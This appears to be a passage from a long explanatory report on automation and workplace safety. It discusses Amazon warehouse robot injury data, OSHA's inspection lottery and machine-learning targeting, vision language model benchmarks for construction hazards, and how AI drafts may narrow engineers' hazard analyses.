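The method can still mislead if centres that installed robots also changed in other ways at the same time, such as by hiring many inexperienced workers. But it is much stronger than comparing Jimblebar with other mines. A mining company that automates its sites one after another could use the same method, with the sites that do not yet have autonomous trucks as the comparison, as long as it records injuries the same way at every site.

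Whether the robots made the warehouses safer depends on how common and how bad each kind of injury was. If a centre had 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, adding robots would change the numbers to 60 and 177, raising the total from 200 to 237. This would still be an improvement if a severe injury is considered at least twice as bad as a non-severe one. If non-severe injuries were three times as common as severe ones to begin with, a severe injury would have to be almost six times as bad for the robots to be an improvement.

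The second case may be closer to Amazon's recent position. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that workers put on light duty by their injuries outnumbered those who lost time by at least three to one in 2024. But Amazon had been automating for years by then, and the mix may have been different before the robots arrived.

Employers also partly decide which category an injury falls into. A sprained wrist counts as severe if the company sends the worker home, and as non-severe if it gives them a desk job for a week. If robotic centres had more light work to offer, some injuries would have been recorded as non-severe instead of severe without being any milder. This could explain part of both results, but probably not all of them, because robots do take over heavy lifting and long walks, and a broken leg usually means time off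 wherever it happens.

### Three answers about the same company

Other comparisons of Amazon's warehouses have had conflicting results. The investigative publication Reveal found that from 2016 to 2019, serious injuries were 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without, according to Engadget. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, and GeekWire reports the size of the difference.

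| Comparison | Years | Result at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016 to 2019 | 50% more serious injuries |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016 to 2020 | 40% fewer severe injuries, 77% more non-severe |
| Amazon | 2022 | 15% fewer recordable injuries, 18% fewer that cost working time |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Reveal and Amazon compared injury rates at two groups of sites, which also differ in size, age and what they handle. Reveal may have counted as serious some injuries that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe, such as those that lead to light duty. Amazon's figures are from a later year, by which time it might have improved the workstations at its robotic sites. Burtch and colleagues' study is the most credible of the three for its own period because of its design, but it doesn't show whether the 77% increase lasted.

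Amazon's injury rates have fallen since then. Its worldwide recordable rate dropped by 43% from 2019 to 2025 and its lost-time rate by 70%, according to People Matters' *Amazon slashes workplace injuries 43%, lost-time incidents fall 70% in recent years*. The company also reports that strains and sprains, the most common injuries, fell by 32% over five years. Over roughly the same period, it spent more than $2.5 billion on safety, including training and better workstations as well as robots, so these figures don't show how much the robots contributed. According to the unions' analysis, injuries at Amazon's US warehouses were still 66% more frequent than at other companies' warehouses in 2024.

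### Faster work

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. In a traditional warehouse, a worker walks between shelves, which takes time but breaks up the work. When robots remove the need to walk, the worker can stand in one place and repeat the same few movements all day. Workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones, according to Reveal's reporting in Carrier Management (2020). A medical officer at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, told Reveal that injuries would rise if people had to lift products faster to keep up with robots.

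The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, a summary from Greenwood's university, George Mason, says workers at robotic sites found the job less exhausting but in some cases described targets two to three times as high. Some felt burnt out and others "zoned out". Non-severe injuries rose most sharply around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when the pace is highest. This supports pace as an explanation, although temporary staff with little training may also be more common at those times.

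As with taxis, the comparison depends on how exposure is measured. If workers handle three times as many items an hour and have 77% more non-severe injuries per hour, the number of these injuries per item falls by 41%. Amazon could truthfully say that fewer people are hurt per parcel, even though a worker is more likely to be hurt on each shift. The hourly rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to take the job. The rate per item also matters for society, because the same parcels need fewer hours of work, but the people who no longer work there benefit only if they find something safer to do.

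The robots may have made good operational decisions even though strains increased. A robot could stop every time a worker stepped in front of it, and the person at the workstation could still develop a sore shoulder from picking 300 items an hour. Managers, who set that rate, could keep the robots, accept a smaller gain in output and rotate people between tasks. This might preserve the fall in severe injuries without the rise in strains.

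The results also apply only to the kinds of robots and jobs that Amazon had before 2021. BTW Media reports that the company received its millionth robot in June 2025, and newer machines do different work. A humanoid robot that picked items could take over the fastest and most repetitive job from a person. It could also fall on someone, or injure a technician who reaches inside to clear a jam. To find out whether it reduces injuries, a warehouse would have to count technicians' injuries as well as pickers', and record light-duty cases as carefully as lost days.

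## Who is better at spotting hazards and choosing what to inspect

It is hard to judge whether software would make better choices than safety professionals, because records don't show what would have happened if the professionals had chosen differently. Careful injury records can show what happened to everyone who worked at a warehouse. But if an inspector visits one factory and not another, nobody learns what a visit to the second factory would have prevented. Likewise, if a supervisor stops a crane because a cable looks worn, nobody learns whether the cable would have held.

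### What inspection records leave out

Suppose an agency can visit 100 of the 1,000 workplaces in its area. Its inspectors choose 100, and an algorithm would have chosen a different 100. A year later, the agency knows only two of the four numbers it needs to compare the two selections.

| Workplaces | Injuries with a visit | Injuries without a visit |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that inspectors chose | 400 | Unknown |
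| The 100 that the algorithm would have chosen | Unknown | 350 |

The number of injuries that visits prevent is the number without visits minus the number with them. If the inspectors' sites would have had 440 injuries without visits, and the algorithm's sites would have had 290 with visits, then the inspectors prevented 40 injuries and the algorithm would have prevented 60. If those figures are instead 480 and 340, the inspectors prevented 80 and the algorithm would have prevented only 10. The agency's records fit both possibilities equally well.

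Comparing injuries with the previous year's total doesn't show how many the inspectors' visits prevented. If injuries at the sites they visited fell from 500 to 400, some or all of that drop might have happened anyway. The inspectors probably chose those sites because they had just had a bad year, and a bad year is often followed by a better one even without a visit.

Researchers call this gap selective labels, because they see outcomes only for the cases that a decision-maker chose. The term comes from research on bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem*). *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed which decision was right when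 software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved. An algorithm that only removes sites from an inspector's list is therefore easier to test than one that adds new sites.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm detain the ten it ranks as riskiest. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. A company could do the same with supervisors who differ in how readily they stop a job. But the method can't test an algorithm that would release somebody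 even the lenient judge detained.

An experiment can avoid relying on such differences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to demand cash bail or release people without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation.

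A judge can err by releasing somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error. But because the researchers chose at random which hearings included the recommendation, the hearings with and without it should have about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well. If judges who see the recommendation release ten fewer such people out of 1,000, they must have demanded cash from ten more. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in total errors between the groups without knowing the total for either.

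Judges agreed with the algorithm in 70% of hearings when they hadn't seen its recommendation and in about 76% when they had, but they made no fewer errors after seeing it. Following the algorithm alone would have tended to produce more errors, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well. The study covers one simple scoring system in one county, so it is weak evidence about safety software. Its design, which compares decisions made with and without a recommendation, would suit workplace decisions such as whether to let a crane keep working.

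### How a lottery tested workplace inspections

The best evidence on choosing workplaces to inspect comes from a lottery run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year, OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used injury reports to make an annual list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could visit and a computer picked that many at random.

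*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to estimate the missing numbers. Its sample has 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, and some workplaces appear in more than one year. Because OSHA assigned entries for inspection at random, the unassigned ones show roughly what would have happened at the others had they not been assigned.

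By the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces selected and 28% of the others. Being selected reduced serious injuries (those that cause days away from work) by about 4%. After adjusting for selected workplaces that weren't inspected and unselected ones that were, Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

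They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. One model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another estimated how many of those an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the most dangerous workplace doesn't always prevent the most injuries. For example, an inspection might prevent only one of 20 expected injuries at a factory where managers ignore the inspector, but four of 12 at a factory where managers fix the machines.

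Both models used information such as past injuries, hours worked, earlier complaints and how promptly the firm paid its bills. The researchers built the models on half of the sample and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different splits. In the test half, the lottery had sent inspectors to some of the workplaces a model would have chosen and not to others. Comparing injuries in these two groups shows how many injuries would have been prevented by inspecting the workplaces the model chose.

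OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the second model predicted inspections would help most. Inspecting those where the first model predicted the most injuries could have prevented nearly as many. Over the decade, better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers with no increase in inspections. The researchers value each serious injury at about $53,500, so the benefit could have been up to $850 million.

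The doubling is a rough figure. Johnson, Levine and Toffel also built the models using only lists up to 2006 and tested them on later ones, as OSHA would have had to do in practice. The benefits were similar, but the standard errors in this comparison were about 30% to 55% of the estimated effects. The sample is mostly factories, and only four of its entries are construction firms.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) casts some doubt on the benefit of the inspections themselves. It found no statistically significant effect on injury rates or on compliance with the rules. According to the report, this doesn't show that the programme had no benefit, and a study could easily miss a reduction of 9%. But if inspections prevent fewer injuries than Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate, better targeting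 would also prevent fewer.

### A better formula than OSHA's

The study compared machine learning models with the way OSHA had chosen workplaces, which was a simple rule based on injury rates from two years earlier, followed by a lottery. The models beat that rule, but the study didn't test the judgement of inspectors. The studies that Paul Meehl collected, by contrast, compared formulas with experts. An experienced inspector who knew that a local foundry had just lost its safety manager might have chosen better than either the rule or the models.

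Some of the gain may also come from sending inspectors to larger workplaces. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the total number of injuries. A warehouse with 2,000 workers and 60 injuries a year has a rate of three per 100, compared with 20 per 100 at a foundry with 50 workers and ten injuries. An inspector can probably prevent more injuries at the warehouse, but each foundry worker is in much more danger. The better choice depends partly on whether the agency should minimise total injuries or protect the people who face the greatest risk.

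Both methods also rely on the injuries that employers report. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that ranking by injury rate misses firms that report inaccurately and those whose dangerous conditions haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. A model that learns from the same reports could miss them too. OSHA visited some workplaces because their reports looked suspiciously low, but Johnson, Levine and Toffel left these out of their sample, so the study can't show whether the models would have found them.

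OSHA still relies heavily on reported injuries. Carrier Management reports that the agency's 2025 criteria select workplaces that have high or rising injury rates, report rates far below their industry's average, or fail to submit the required form. Including workplaces with very low reported rates is a sensible precaution, and a machine learning system would need a similar one.

### Would employers change their behaviour?

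The estimate assumes that changing how OSHA chooses workplaces wouldn't change how uninspected employers behave. If employers are careful mainly because they fear a visit, some might relax once they learned that the algorithm was unlikely to choose them. Choosing workplaces by expected benefit creates an especially awkward incentive, because visiting a company that ignores inspectors would seem to achieve little, and that company might get fewer visits.

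Johnson, Levine and Toffel tested the assumption using workplaces close to the cut-off for OSHA's lists. Those just above it were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years than those just below it. They then looked only at workplaces that OSHA had not assigned for inspection, so that any difference would come from the threat of a visit. They found no significant difference in later injuries, and no sign that employers had reported slightly fewer injuries to stay below the cut-off.

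This evidence doesn't settle how employers would respond to a new system. The most precise of the three comparisons is compatible with anything from about 4% fewer injuries to 8% more, and another with a fall of about 11%. Employers also had little chance to respond to the threat of inspection. OSHA sent some of them letters about their high injury rates, but didn't tell them they were on a target list until an inspector arrived. The cut-offs were hard to predict because they usually changed each year and depended on injuries from two years before. If OSHA published its new criteria, or if consultants worked them out, employers might behave quite differently.

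### Testing models on photographs of building sites

Older software for spotting hazards could detect objects such as helmets or ladders, but often not the relations between them. For example, it might detect a tool but not whether it was stored in a cabinet or lying where somebody could trip over it. Newer models that take both images and text can describe a whole scene and compare it with written safety rules.

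Adil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction*, gave several vision language models safety guidelines and 1,100 images of construction sites. GPT-4o had the highest BERTScore, 0.906, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.888. BERTScore measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text, so 0.906 doesn't mean that GPT-4o found 91% of the hazards. A description that wrongly says a worker is wearing a harness could still score well, because it differs from the correct description by only one word, even though the error could be fatal. Both models are also several generations old.

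*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, more direct test of whether models can recognise hazards. The researchers selected about 3,000 images from a collection of more than 100,000 images and written records from inspections at over 50 construction locations between July and November 2025. Construction safety experts decided what hazard, if any, each selected image showed.

In 2,200 tasks, each model had to choose the main hazard from four options that people often confuse, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. In another 1,114, it had to describe the hazard or confirm that there wasn't one. The best model scored close to 60 out of 100 overall, and Cui and colleagues conclude that current models are far from reliable at this work.

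That score doesn't show whether models are worse than people, because the experts wrote the answer key and so are right by definition. They had to discuss ambiguous images before agreeing, which suggests that one expert working alone would not always have matched the key. People on real sites overlook hazards too, and Adil and colleagues blame this partly on constantly changing conditions. Neither the 0.906 nor the 60 is a fair human benchmark, which would be the score of site workers and safety officers who answered the same questions about the same images.

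The images were also harder than those from a typical day's work. Cui and colleagues selected images that were difficult for a small model, then removed near-duplicates before the experts made their checks. This makes the test better at separating good models from bad ones, but the score is a poor estimate of how many hazards a model would find on an ordinary site.

On the other hand, the selection of images may have favoured models. The images came from safety inspections, so somebody had already chosen what to photograph, and a hazard behind a wall that no inspector looked behind would be missing. This is another form of selective labels, and it affects both software trained on such photographs and tests that use them. A person on site can also walk round the wall, listen to a failing motor or ask a worker what happens next, but a model with a single photograph cannot.

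### The cost of false alarms

*SafeBuild-Bench* includes images without hazards, so a model can't get full marks for detection by always raising an alarm. But its detection rate combines missed hazards and false alarms into one figure. If 90% of the images in a test showed a hazard, a model that always raised an alarm would still score 90%.

The balance would be very different on a real site. Suppose cameras take 10,000 images a day, of which 100 show a hazard. A model that catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless images would raise 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones. Only one alert in 12 would be real, and a busy supervisor might soon stop checking them. A safety officer who found 60 of the hazards and raised only ten false alarms could be more useful, unless the 30 extra hazards the model caught were likely to kill someone.

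GPT-4o graded the models' written descriptions by comparing each one with the experts' description, which adds some uncertainty to the scores. Two people checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with it in 88% to 90% of cases about whether the model being tested had handled the hazard correctly. They agreed with each other about as often, so GPT-4o was a reasonable substitute for a human grader. But because graders sometimes disagree, small differences between models' scores deserve little weight.

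### Language models in hazard analysis

Engineers also look for hazards on paper before a machine or plant starts operating. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if a flow were too high, too low or reversed. A language model can produce a first draft of such a study in minutes. Do the engineers who check that draft find as many hazards as they would have without it?

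*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several attempts to measure what the models contribute. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. Qi and colleagues tested four models on hazard and operability studies and found that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed.

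These percentages measure how much of the output was good, not how many of the real hazards it included. A model that writes 100 scenarios, 30 of them valid, could still be very helpful if ten of those 30 had never occurred to the engineers, but it could also miss a hazard that later kills somebody. Nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete before the equipment being analysed goes into use, and experienced engineers often analyse the same system in different ways.

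Siddique offers a theory of how an AI draft might narrow what engineers consider, and calls this effect the competence shadow. Engineers may look only for the types of hazard in the draft, spend most of their time checking it instead of searching for other hazards, and doubt any hazard they find that the draft doesn't mention. Managers may also give engineers less time because the draft arrived so quickly.

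The theory multiplies these effects together. In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, 80% of possible hazards remain within the engineer's view, 30% of the usual effort is left for searching, and 70% of new findings survive the engineer's doubts. Managers also cut the time available to 60% of what it was. The engineer therefore finds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%, of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, or about 68% of all hazards.

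| Way of working | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis and AI only handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer makes a list first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose the numbers behind these percentages as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because the 88% comes from three engineers while the baseline has only one. With one engineer and the AI working separately, the same formula gives 84%, slightly below the baseline.

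The 90% depends on the engineer having enough time to make a full list first. If managers cut that time by 40%, as in the example with the AI draft, and the engineer's results fell in proportion, the total would be about 67%. The paper also contains an arithmetic mistake. It says reviewing an AI draft would match an unaided engineer if the AI found at least 74% of hazards, but its formula gives about 84%.

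It may still help for engineers to write their own list before seeing the AI's. Radiologists did much worse when they saw a wrong suggestion from AI, and those in the successful Swedish mammography trial looked at unmarked images first. Writing the list first adds little work if engineers would have written one anyway. It is a reasonable precaution based on evidence from other fields, but it still needs to be tested with safety engineers.

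### How to run a fair trial

A fair trial of software that chooses inspections could use OSHA's lottery, but first have inspectors and the algorithm each choose sites from the same list of workplaces. The agency would set aside the sites both chose, since they can't show which chooser is better. It would then visit a random half of the sites that only the inspectors chose and a random half of those that only the algorithm chose. Comparing later injuries at visited and unvisited sites in each group would show how many injuries the visits prevented.

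The trial would have to be large, because in Johnson, Levine and Toffel's data an inspection prevents about half a serious injury a year, while the number of injuries typically differs from the model's prediction by almost four. If visits to the algorithm's sites prevented twice as many injuries as visits to the inspectors' sites, the agency would need roughly 2,000 workplaces in each of the four groups, or 8,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about half the sample OSHA's lottery produced in ten years, so the trial is feasible for a national regulator but not for a single mine.

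A third list would show whether inspectors and software do better together. Other inspectors would choose sites themselves, then revise their choices after seeing the algorithm's ranking. This would add about 4,000 workplaces. The agency should also visit a small random sample of sites on none of the lists, because otherwise it would learn nothing about dangers that both the inspectors and the algorithm missed.

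An agency that can inspect only a small share of workplaces already leaves most of them out, so choosing among similar ones by lottery for a trial doesn't reduce the number of visits. It would still be wrong to leave a dangerous workplace unvisited for the sake of research if the agency could have visited it, so urgent complaints and reports of immediate danger should stay outside the trial.

The same visits could test whether inspectors or software are better at spotting hazards. An inspector would walk through the site and list the hazards, while the software produced its own list from video of the same route. A second team, with more time, would then check every item without knowing which list it came from. Using a separate team means that neither the inspector nor the software decides which hazards are real. The team would count false alarms separately and record how badly each confirmed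 hazard could hurt someone.

The two lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose the inspector finds 30 real hazards and the software finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The software found 18 of the inspector's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all hazards, then there are 40 in total. Together they found 36, so both missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for a person to see is often hard for a camera too.

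The agency could test how employers respond to the algorithm's criteria by publishing them in some regions and keeping them secret in others. If reported injuries fell more where the criteria were published, the agency would have to check medical or insurance records to see whether workplaces had become safer or employers had merely stopped reporting. Counting injuries would take several years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the software. The agency could use the number of confirmed hazards to decide whether to continue with each new version, as long as it later checked that finding more hazards had led to fewer injuries.
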